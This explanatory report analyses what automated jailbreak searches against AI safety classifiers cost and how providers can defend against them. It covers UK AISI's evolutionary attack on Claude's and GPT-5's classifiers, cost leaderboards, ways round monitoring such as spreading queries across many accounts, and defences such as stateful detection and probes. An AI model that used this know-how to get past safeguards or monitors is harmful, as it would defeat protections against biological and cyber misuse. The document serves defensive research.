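The institute's successful runs improved quickly for much of the time, but they too sometimes went many rounds without advancing before recovering. A pause therefore doesn't prove that a search has failed. A search can pause even when it has useful feedback, as Liu and colleagues' plain genetic algorithm did.

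The institute presents its theory as a way to diagnose what drives or blocks progress, with no guarantee that a search will succeed. It lists several simplifications:

- The theory assumes an infinite population, while real ones lose variety through drift.
- It mostly assumes exact fitness values, while a real search estimates them from a limited number of tests and may rank candidates wrongly.
- Its convergence results use a gradual cutoff between survivors and non-survivors, while the actual program uses a sharp one.
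- It treats mutation as a fixed random process, while real edits may depend on the length of the text and other practical rules.

These simplifications matter less for the stall than for the institute's account of how a search succeeds. The Price identity is arithmetic and holds for a population of any size. A gradual cutoff gives equal weights to candidates with equal scores, as does a sharp cutoff with random tie-breaking. Assuming an infinite population understates the stall, because such a population always contains a success.

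The more important assumption is that passing candidates are rare and scattered. The analysis also assumes that mutation makes small changes. If passing candidates instead formed a connected region near the starting population, drift might reach it fairly soon, even with every score tied at zero. Nobody has mapped where the passing inputs lie for a deployed classifier.

The stall also depends on the classifier giving consistent answers. The institute did not study highly random classifiers, which might pass one candidate in 0.1% of attempts and another in 0.2%. Selection could in principle favour the second candidate because its fitness is higher. But an attacker would need to test each candidate about 12,000 times to detect the difference at two standard deviations, and a search that compares thousands of candidates would have to repeat this testing many times.

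## How many queries the search needs

### Generations, candidates and tests

Three numbers determine how many queries an evolutionary search uses:

queries = generations × new candidates per generation × tests per candidate

Suppose a program creates 32 children per generation and runs for 100 generations. With one test per child, it uses 3,200 queries, plus a few to score the starting population. With ten tests per child it uses 32,000, and with 1,000 tests per child it uses 3.2 million.

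Each candidate needs only one query when that query reveals its exact fitness. This was true in many early attacks on image classifiers, because those classifiers return the same scores whenever they receive the same picture. Lapid, Haramaty and Sipper (2022) could therefore calculate the maximum number of queries as generations times population size in *An Evolutionary, Gradient-Free, Query-Efficient, Black-Box Algorithm for Generating Adversarial Instances*. Their program used a population of 70 altered images and ran for up to 600 generations on small pictures and 1,200 on larger ones, so the limits were 42,000 and 84,000 queries. It stopped at the first wrong label, usually long before the limit. Against one ImageNet classifier, the median was one query with the largest allowed changes to the picture and 276 with the smallest.

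A search for a universal jailbreak needs more tests per candidate, because the program must estimate a pass rate across many harmful requests. If the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input, repeating a request adds no information, so each test needs a different request.

### Telling two pass rates apart

The number of tests depends on how small a difference the program has to detect. Suppose a candidate has a true pass rate of 0.50 and its child has one of 0.55. Statisticians often plan a comparison so that two equally good candidates would appear to differ only 5% of the time (the significance level), while a real difference of the expected size would show up 80% of the time (the power). For pass rates p and q, the number of independent tests each candidate needs is about

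n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. For 0.50 and 0.55, the formula gives 7.84 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560.

| Pass rates compared | Tests of each candidate |
|---|---|
| 0.50 and 0.70 | 90 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 385 |
| 0.50 and 0.55 | 1,560 |
| 0.50 and 0.52 | 9,800 |
| 0.50 and 0.51 | 39,200 |

Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of tests needed. Small mutations often make small differences, so the number of tests per child can become the largest of the three factors. At 1,560 tests per child, the 100-generation example would use about 5 million queries.

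Differences are hardest to measure when nearly every candidate fails. Distinguishing success rates of 0.1% and 0.2% with 80% power takes about 23,500 tests of each candidate, rather than the 12,000 in the earlier example. Distinguishing 25% from 50% with the same power takes only about 55.

However, a search can work with much less certainty than a scientist would want. It makes thousands of comparisons, and it can progress if it chooses the better candidate somewhat more often than the worse one. With ten tests each, a candidate with a pass rate of 0.55 beats one with a pass rate of 0.50 about 59% of the time, if the program breaks ties at random. This rises to 69% with 50 tests each and 99.7% with 1,560. With fewer tests, more candidates survive by luck, and elitism can then keep them in the population.

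The 1,560 figure also depends on testing the two candidates on separate random samples of requests. Testing both on the same requests usually reduces the figure, because an unusually hard request then counts against both.

Checking one finished candidate against a fixed standard is easier than comparing two, because only one pass rate is unknown. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) calculated in *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, that confirming an attack works on more than 75% of requests takes 103 tests if its true success rate is 85%. If the true rate is 80%, their formula gives 441 tests.

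They also estimated how much an attacker would save by trying each candidate on a few requests first and running the full check only on the promising ones. In the median risk domain, this reduced the estimated cost of finding a universal jailbreak from $925 to $164 on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, and from about $3,300 to $393 on Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### What UK AISI's attack cost

In February 2026, UK AISI reported in *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* that a modified evolutionary search got past two deployed classifiers with only one-bit feedback. These were the version of Constitutional Classifiers that guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5 against biological misuse and OpenAI's input classifier for GPT-5. UK AISI attacked both in November 2025, and also tested the search on a simple classifier it had built from GPT-4.1-nano.

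| Target | Queries | Total price | Price per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitutional Classifiers | 660,000 | $330 | $0.50 |
| GPT-5's input classifier | 800,000 | $210 | $0.26 |
| GPT-4.1-nano test classifier | 25,000–30,000 | not given | – |

Attacking the deployed classifiers took at least 22 times as many queries as attacking the test classifier, so an estimate based on a simple stand-in can be far too low for a real system. Even 660,000 queries would cover only 423 candidates at 1,560 tests each, so the institute's search almost certainly used far fewer tests per candidate.

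The institute tested the attack on harmful biology questions that the search had not used, and scored the answers against a list of technical details that a full answer should contain. Both systems scored 0% without the attack. With it, Claude averaged 25.5%, or 68% when the testers added basic follow-up prompting, and GPT-5 averaged 75.6%. These averages exclude empty replies, so they measure how detailed the answers were, not how often the systems answered. The institute also gave the two systems different sets of questions, so the scores don't show which was better protected.

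Taking the best of 50 attempts at each question raised the scores to 39.9%, 80.4% and 94.3%. An attacker who wanted answers that good would need up to 50 queries per question, or more with follow-up prompting, in addition to the queries used to develop the attack.

### What the totals leave out

The $330 and $210 cover only queries. The method took months of research and development. According to a 2026 article in The Indian Express, institute staff below senior leadership earn up to about $195,000 a year. At that salary, one month of a researcher's time costs about $16,000, nearly 50 times the $330 spent on queries against Claude.

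Most of this work needs doing only once. Now that UK AISI has a working program, it could presumably attack another classifier for a few hundred dollars plus the time needed to adapt the program. An outsider would have to redo much of the development because UK AISI withheld some details of the method. UK AISI says a researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce the attack, even with its help.

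The totals also exclude the work a person did to find the jailbreak for the main model. The institute ran the search from accounts exempt from bans. An ordinary account would probably have been banned before it could send hundreds of thousands of queries, many of them flagged.

Anthropic confirmed that this was the first fully automated black-box attack it knew of to succeed against Constitutional Classifiers, and that the attack would have counted as a universal jailbreak in its bug bounty. OpenAI confirmed that it was the first automated attack it knew of to beat GPT-5's input classifier without starting from human-written attacks. Both companies also replicated the attack with the institute. This is good evidence that the attack worked and was new, but it doesn't show that someone with an ordinary account could have carried it out.

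The program used roughly twice as many queries against Claude as there were chats in Anthropic's 2025 public contest. This comparison is only rough because a chat may contain several queries, and the contestants faced an earlier version of the classifiers and had a grader's help.

### Attacks that can read the reply

Attacks that learn from the text of a reply reportedly need far fewer queries. *Break Me If You Can* (2026) compares several of them by the average number of queries per successful jailbreak. It gives 35.3 for PAIR and 26.4 for TAP, two methods from 2023 in which a second language model rewrites the prompt after each failure. It gives 40 to 50 for Tempest (2025) and 7.9 for its own method.

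These figures are mainly of historical interest, and they don't mean that an attack with one-bit feedback needs 20,000 times as many queries. PAIR looks for a prompt that works on one request, while the institute's search produced an attack that worked on many. Spread over 1,000 requests, 660,000 queries come to 660 per request. The targets also differ, since the earlier methods mainly had to overcome a model's refusal training and the institute was attacking a dedicated classifier.

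Researchers also disagree about what to count. The averages for PAIR and TAP include calls to the attacker's own model as well as to the target. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for using calls to the target as the main measure and reporting calls to the attacker's model separately. Every black-box attack has to call the target. Providers restrict those calls through quotas, rate limits and account suspensions, but an attacker can run its own model as often as it can afford to.

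A success rate means little without the number of queries behind it. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual rate gives the same credit to an attack that succeeds on the first query as to one that uses its whole budget. It proposes a score that discounts slow successes, but with the settings in its experiments the discount is at most 20%, so even a very slow attack can score well. *TRACE* (2026) uses a simpler measure:

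cost per success = average budget per request / success rate

*Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tested an attack guided by detailed feedback from a judge model. Against Claude Haiku 5.5, the attack succeeded on 14% of requests with a limit of five queries and on 31% with a limit of 40. If it used every query it was allowed, it needed about 36 queries per success at the lower limit and 129 at the higher one. On five open-source models, its success rate averaged 84.4% with a limit of ten queries, and raising the limit to 40 added only 2.4 percentage points.

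*ContextualJailbreak* (2026) found a similar pattern with an evolutionary search. With a limit of ten attempts per request, the search had a 100% success rate on Qwen3-8B and 96% on Llama 3.1 70B, and doubling the limit raised these rates very little. Other models tested took more attempts. An attempt can involve several queries, so these numbers are not directly comparable with those for PAIR or TAP.

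### A price in dollars

FAR.AI's leaderboard, published in July 2026, measures safeguards by how much it costs to find a universal jailbreak. Timm and colleagues collected 67 known techniques, mostly from public sources, and combined them at random into 1,000 attacks. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in any one of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber.

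| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attacks | Average cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | above $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | above $14,200 |

Timm and colleagues fixed their attacks in advance and didn't change them in response to the target's answers, so this was not an evolutionary search. They left out methods that adapt to the target, naming the institute's attack as an example, because they considered such methods too expensive to run across so many attacks and requests. They acknowledge that adaptive methods can be especially effective against the strongest safeguards, where fixed attacks tend to stop making progress. The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore don't show how either model would hold up against an evolutionary search.

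The $14,200 is a statistical lower limit on the average cost of finding a working attack, not an estimate of that cost. If 1,000 random attacks all fail, we can be 95% confident that the true success rate is below about 0.3%. At exactly 0.3%, an attacker would need about 333 tries on average, and the dollar figure is based on that number. A lucky attacker could pay much less, since at that rate there is a 26% chance of finding a working attack in the first 100 tries. FAR.AI reports the same limit for every model and domain in which it found no working attack, so the figure reflects the size of the test more than the strength of any one safeguard.

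The lower prices also depend on how they are calculated. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says that a universal jailbreak for cyber requests on Grok 4.5 cost $24. The technical report gives a second estimate, $206, for the same model and domain. This estimate assumes an attacker who tests candidates one at a time until one passes a full check, and it discounts near-duplicate successes. Both methods rank the models in the same order.

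The announcement also says that an attack that worked in every domain cost $58. The technical report doesn't support this, because an attack needed to work in only one domain to count, and the random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on any of the four models.

Knowing which techniques work greatly reduces the number of tries needed. When an experienced red-teamer chose the combinations, 385 of 500 attacks were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 of 500 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. That is about one success every 1.3 tries on Grok and every 2.2 on Gemini, compared with every 16 and 56 for the random search. The red-teamer's attacks still produced no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

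The institute's $330 and FAR.AI's $14,200 don't show that evolutionary search is 43 times cheaper, because the institute attacked older models and its figure leaves out development. The two kinds of query also differ in price. FAR.AI's averages imply that it spent about $3,700 on random attacks against Grok 4.5. The first round alone took 40,000 prompts, so each prompt cost up to nine cents, compared with a twentieth of a cent in the institute's attack on Claude. FAR.AI needed full answers from a model set to reason at length, while the institute needed only to know whether the classifier had flagged the input.

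### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute has also measured safeguards by how long its experts take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two unnamed models released six months apart. Finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took ten minutes on the first model and more than seven hours on the second, about 40 times as long. The experts broke the first model with a publicly known attack but had to develop a new one for the second.

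Other comparisons show that protection was uneven at the time. Attacks on two recent models from different companies took 30 minutes for one and five hours for the other. On a single model, attacks took five hours for biological requests and ten minutes for another kind of harmful request. An attack on an open-weight model took 20 minutes.

These times include the time spent devising an attack, which a query count leaves out. But they depend on who is attacking and what they already know, and the institute expects a novice to take far longer than its experts. The 40-fold increase comes from only two models and partly reflects whether a ready-made attack happened to exist. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, called time a "pretty rough metric" and said the team was working on better ones.

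The most recent figure is from spring 2026, when the team took about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model, according to The Indian Express. The same article says the team used a custom program to send thousands of prompts to another chatbot. As programs like this do more of the work, expert hours become a poorer guide to the number of queries, because an expert might spend an afternoon starting and checking a search that sends hundreds of thousands of them.

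## What defenders can see and do

### The trace a search leaves

A search that sends hundreds of thousands of queries may cost its operator only a few hundred dollars, but every query passes through the provider's servers. The provider can see each query's text, the account that sent it, when it was sent, and the classifier's internal score and decision.

The queries of an evolutionary search resemble one another because mutations are small and new candidates keep coming from the same few survivors. In the earlier example of 100-bit strings, about 92% of children differ from their parent in at most two bits. A search for a universal jailbreak also sends each candidate many times, attached to different requests, so long runs of its queries share much of their text.

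The search also triggers flags, because one-bit feedback can rank candidates only if some of them are flagged. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* names the large number of flags as the attack's main limitation. For example, if the classifier flagged half of the 660,000 queries sent to Claude, the attack would have triggered 330,000 flags.

Flags are much rarer in ordinary use. Anthropic reported that the practical version of its classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of queries. At that rate, a typical user would see one false flag in about 260 queries.

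### From logs to bans

To monitor queries in batches, the provider first has to log them. Recording the account, the time and the classifier's decision is enough to count flags, but comparing queries also requires storing their text or a compressed form of it. The provider then groups the records by account, and links accounts that appear to belong to the same person because they share a payment card or phone number, or send nearly identical text. When a group looks suspicious, the provider can refuse its queries, limit their rate, ask a person to review them or ban the accounts.

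*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* recommends running some of these checks in real time and others afterwards, and combining simple rules with analysis of behaviour. This is standard practice in cybersecurity, where defenders accept that some attempts will get through and design the whole system to cope with them. Anthropic lists offline monitoring among the safeguards for Claude Fable 5, along with classifiers, access controls and safety training.

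Defenders who review queries after the fact can use slower, more thorough methods, but an automated search sends its queries quickly. UK AISI dates its attack on GPT-5's classifier to 6–7 November 2025. If all 800,000 queries fell within those two days, they averaged more than four per second, and a review at the end of the first day would have come after about half of them.

An automatic ban reacts sooner. Suppose the classifier flags half of a search's queries and the provider bans an account at its 20th flag. The account then lasts 40 queries on average and has less than a 1% chance of lasting more than 60. Carefully comparing pass rates of 0.50 and 0.55 takes 1,560 tests of each candidate, or 3,120 queries, which would use up about 78 accounts. With ten tests per candidate, one account would be enough for two rough comparisons.

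At 40 queries per account, 660,000 queries would take 16,500 accounts. The institute paid about two cents for every 40 queries to Claude, so even at two cents each, the accounts would double the bill. At a dollar each, they would cost 50 times as much as the queries. A ban doesn't erase the attacker's progress, because the population of candidates is stored on the attacker's own computer. The ban's effect depends on the price of the next account and on whether the provider recognizes the same person behind it.

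The number of flags that triggers a ban also affects honest users. The table assumes that the classifier flags half of the search's queries and 0.38% of a typical user's. For a specialist whose work often resembles a forbidden subject, such as a toxicologist, the table uses an invented rate of 10%.

| Flags before a ban | Queries per account, search | Accounts for 660,000 queries | Queries before a ban, typical user | Queries before a ban, specialist |
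|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 66,000 | 1,300 | 50 |
| 20 | 40 | 16,500 | 5,300 | 200 |
| 100 | 200 | 3,300 | 26,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 330 | 260,000 | 10,000 |

A lifetime limit on flags eventually bans everyone who uses the service enough, so it is better to count flags over a limited number of queries. If the limit is 20 flags in 100 queries, the search would collect about 50 and a typical user would almost never collect more than two or three. The toxicologist would reach 20 in only one batch in 500. But a toxicologist who sent 100 queries every day would have about an even chance of losing the account within a year, and the risk would be higher if the flags clustered around particular projects. A provider therefore needs some way to tell the toxicologist from the search program, and may be able to do so by measuring how similar the queries are to each other.

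### Comparing new queries with stored ones

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019), in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*, proposed a defence for image classifiers that return only a label. "Stateful" means that the system remembers earlier queries. A neural network converts each image into a list of 256 numbers, and pictures that look alike get similar lists. For every new query x, the system finds the 50 most similar stored queries from the same user and averages their distances:

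d(x) = [distance(x, x₁) + … + distance(x, x₅₀)] / 50

If the average falls below a threshold, the system treats the query as part of an attack. The provider can then ban the account and clear its stored queries. Chen and colleagues set the threshold so that 0.1% of their training images would trigger an alarm if they arrived in random order.

The researchers tested the system with two standard attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. To measure how much the system hindered the attacker, they let each attack continue after every detection, as if the attacker had opened a new account.

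| Attack | Average queries | Average detections | Queries per detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES, which estimates a gradient from clusters of similar images | 325,200 | 6,377 | 51 |
| Boundary Attack | 14,720 | 288 | 51 |

The last column shows that the detector caught both attacks almost as early as it could, since it needs 50 stored queries before it can raise an alarm and starts again from zero after each alarm. Both attacks still succeeded every time, but the defence would have forced an attacker to use hundreds or thousands of accounts to alter one picture.

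*Blacklight* (2020) criticizes this design for detecting only a small proportion of an attack's queries and resetting after each detection, which leaves it vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. The criticism matters most if the provider only rejects the query that triggers the alarm, because the attacker still gets answers to the other 50. It matters less if the provider bans the account and accounts are expensive.

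Blacklight's detector compares short codes computed from rounded pixel values, which takes much less computation than comparing neural network outputs. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (2023) reports that Blacklight and similar defences have cut the success rate of leading black-box attacks to as low as 0%. Attackers can weaken stateful detection by adapting to it, although Chen and colleagues could not completely defeat their own system.

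Defenders can also look for queries that the classifier is uncertain about, rather than queries that resemble each other. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) describes boundary detection, which counts the queries for which the classifier's two most likely labels have nearly equal probabilities. Accounts with many such queries are suspicious, because attacks tend to work close to the point where the label changes. With a safeguard classifier, the provider could count queries that score just above or below the blocking threshold, using scores that only the provider can see. However, an attacker whose queries score this close to the threshold may already be close to success.

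These experiments used images, but language-model services receive far more harmless repetition. An application that puts the same page of instructions before every customer's question sends thousands of nearly identical prompts a day. It would look like an attack if defenders checked only for similarity, but very few of its queries should trigger the classifier. Similarity combined with frequent flags is much stronger evidence of an attack than either alone.

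UK AISI recommends batch-level monitoring because of the number of flags its attack produced, though it didn't test a monitoring system. It says both Anthropic and OpenAI have since developed measures specifically against the attack, but doesn't describe them.

### Judging one interaction at a time

Better classifiers can help even if a search eventually gets past them, because they lengthen the search, which costs the attacker more and gives monitoring more to detect. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* says that the attack is difficult to prevent completely with defences that look at single interactions, but that some of these defences should make it slower and more complex.

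The strings that the institute's search produced look like random fragments of words and code, so a filter for improbable text is an obvious candidate. Such a filter uses a language model to estimate how likely each token is, given the text before it. The usual measure is perplexity:

perplexity = e^(−average of log p)

Here p is the probability of each token. If three tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/10 and 1/50, the perplexity is 10. If every token had a probability of 1/50,000, which is closer to what you would expect from random tokens, the perplexity would be 50,000.

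Plenty of legitimate text is also improbable, including chemical names, serial numbers, damaged files and languages that the filtering model handles poorly. A strict threshold would block some of this text, and a loose one would catch only the strangest strings. The filter also can't detect jailbreaks made of ordinary sentences, as many of those written by people are.

Anthropic has shared preliminary findings on three other defences against the institute's attack. The paper's appendix summarizes these findings without figures and describes each defence only as something that "may" help.

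Defenders can use a classifier that reads the main model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Cunningham and colleagues include small classifiers of this kind, called probes, in Constitutional Classifiers++. Anthropic found that probes may resist the attack better than classifiers that read text, possibly because strings that fool them are harder to find. This is plausible because a separate text classifier can misclassify a string that the main model interprets correctly. A probe uses the main model's own representation of the string, so an input that hides the harmful meaning from the probe may also hide it from the model that has to answer. But the main model could still represent the meaning in a form that the probe has not learned to recognize.

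OpenAI is working on a similar defence. Kumari's *Explained* (Business Standard, November 2026) describes the company's activation classifiers, which can interrupt an answer as the model generates it and block the model's use of outside tools.

Anthropic found that training a classifier on successful attack strings may help it detect new strings from the same method. Earlier results from this kind of training were mixed, and a proper test would require running a new search against the retrained classifier. UK AISI stresses that its method is a general algorithm, not a single flaw that a developer can patch.

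Anthropic reports that a service may be more robust if it picks at random between two similarly trained classifiers for each query, even when each classifier is vulnerable by itself. A jailbreak that always gets past classifier A but never past classifier B would fail half the time. Someone using it would have one chance in 1,024 of getting ten answers in a row, and an account with a limit of 20 flags would last about 40 queries. Random choice also makes the search harder because it adds noise to the scores.

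Running both classifiers on every query and blocking whatever either one flags would stop this jailbreak completely. It would take twice the computation and could nearly double the false flags, whereas choosing one classifier at random keeps computation and false flags at the level of a single classifier. Neither method stops a string that gets past both classifiers, and two classifiers with similar training probably share some weaknesses.

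A developer can also lower the score at which a classifier blocks. Anthropic calls the extra range of blocked scores a safety margin, and made it wider for the cybersecurity classifiers on Claude Fable 5 than for earlier models. These classifiers are meant to block requests such as exploit development and allow ordinary debugging, but the wider margin also blocks many low-risk requests in between. An attacker must then lower a harmful request's score further to get it through. But honest users are also flagged more often, which makes each flag weaker evidence of an attack, so a provider that widens the margin may need to raise the number of flags that leads to a ban.

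### Where monitoring falls short

On a large service, even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. At Chen and colleagues' rate of 0.1%, a million harmless queries a day would produce about 1,000. If a real attack added 20 more alarms, only about 2% of the total would be genuine. Banning users at the first alarm would also be harsh, because an honest user who sent 1,000 queries would have a 63% chance of triggering at least one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a lower rate may be necessary in practice.

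Their estimate also assumes that harmless queries arrive in random order. Real users often send similar queries in a row, and *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* gives the example of stills from a security camera. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) likewise objects to comparing queries in pairs because two harmless queries may happen to be very similar.

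Monitoring also requires keeping records of what people ask, which for a chatbot may include medical problems or business secrets. Chen and colleagues store the encoded form of each image for a limited time, partly to reduce the privacy risk. Encoding text would also help, but a provider would still need the original wording to check whether an alarm was justified. Counting flags reveals much less about the user than storing queries does, but it gives the provider less evidence for telling a toxicologist from an attacker.

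An attacker who spreads a search over many accounts can keep each one below the limit, so the provider has to link the accounts. These links can be wrong, since colleagues may share a payment card and students with the same homework may send nearly the same question. A company's account may also carry the traffic of thousands of customers, and banning it would punish all of them for what one did. The provider can avoid this only if the company passes on an identifier for each customer.

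Detecting every search would not stop jailbreaks that are already finished. Chen and colleagues note that their system cannot detect an attack prepared entirely on another model, because it leaves no sequence of queries to find. The same applies to a jailbreak someone else developed. If it gets past the classifier nine times in ten, an account with a limit of 20 flags lasts 200 queries on average, and about 180 of them pass. Monitoring can catch a search early because searching produces many failed queries, but a finished jailbreak produces far fewer.

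Defenders can't monitor private copies of an open-weight model. Anyone can download the model and run it without logs, bans or a separate classifier. A company that hosts the model for others can still monitor its own service. On a private copy, the only remaining safeguard is the model's own training, which can be weak. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, the AI safety company Gray Swan found open-weight models generally easier to manipulate than closed ones. Gray Swan tested prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Within 15 attempts, the attacks compromised Nvidia's open Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time and Google's Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time.

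A ban also applies only to the service that issues it, so an attacker can move to another with weaker safeguards. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* is subtitled "Frontier AI Is Only as Safe as Its Weakest Model". This is true of harms that any of the models could assist with, but less true when only the most capable model can do the task.

### Rating discovery and deployment

Monitoring and bans make a jailbreak harder to find but do less to limit its use afterwards. The Jailbreak Rating Framework, a proposed system for rating jailbreaks that unlock help with cyberattacks, distinguishes between finding a jailbreak and using it. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released version 1.0 in November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, the framework gives each jailbreak four scores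 from 0 to 3 and is roughly comparable to CVSS, the standard system for rating software vulnerabilities.

| Score | 0 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing models and tools | Similar to the model without safeguards |
| Capability scope | One specific action or target | At least two unrelated kinds of cyber work, without redesign |
| Ease of deployment | An expert has to steer it | A novice can run it with little effort |
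| Ease of discovery | Needs heavy spending, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a final rating from low to critical. Capability gain counts most, so a jailbreak that offers nothing beyond what is already available gets a low rating even if it is easy to find.

UK AISI's attack falls outside the framework because it concerned biology, but it shows why discovery and deployment need separate scores. The testers were exempt from bans, which counts as privileged access and by itself points to a 0 for discovery, even though the queries against Claude cost only $330. Deployment would probably score higher, since the finished string worked on questions the search had never used. It would not necessarily get a 3, because a user also needed a jailbreak for the main model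 and, for the fullest answers, some follow-up prompting.

If someone published a working jailbreak string, its discovery score would quickly rise from 0 to 3, even though neither the model nor the jailbreak had changed. Bans would have kept the score low before publication, but afterwards the developer would have to block the string itself.

Anthropic had published a similar draft in July 2026, with an overall scale from 0 to 4. Its discoverability score is 0 for a technique that takes months of specialist work or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, and the institute's attack meets both descriptions. A separate score for ease of weaponization measures how much more effort and skill an attacker who already has the technique needs to build a working attack. The total sets a minimum, which reviewers may raise but not lower. One reason to raise it is that the developer won't have a fix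 soon, which could be true of an attack on a general weakness of classifiers.

The Forum is taking comments on its framework until 21 December 2026 and, according to Tom's Hardware, advises against relying on it before then. Ratings from different years will also be hard to compare, because both systems measure capability gain against the tools available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to find the flaw just before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects it.
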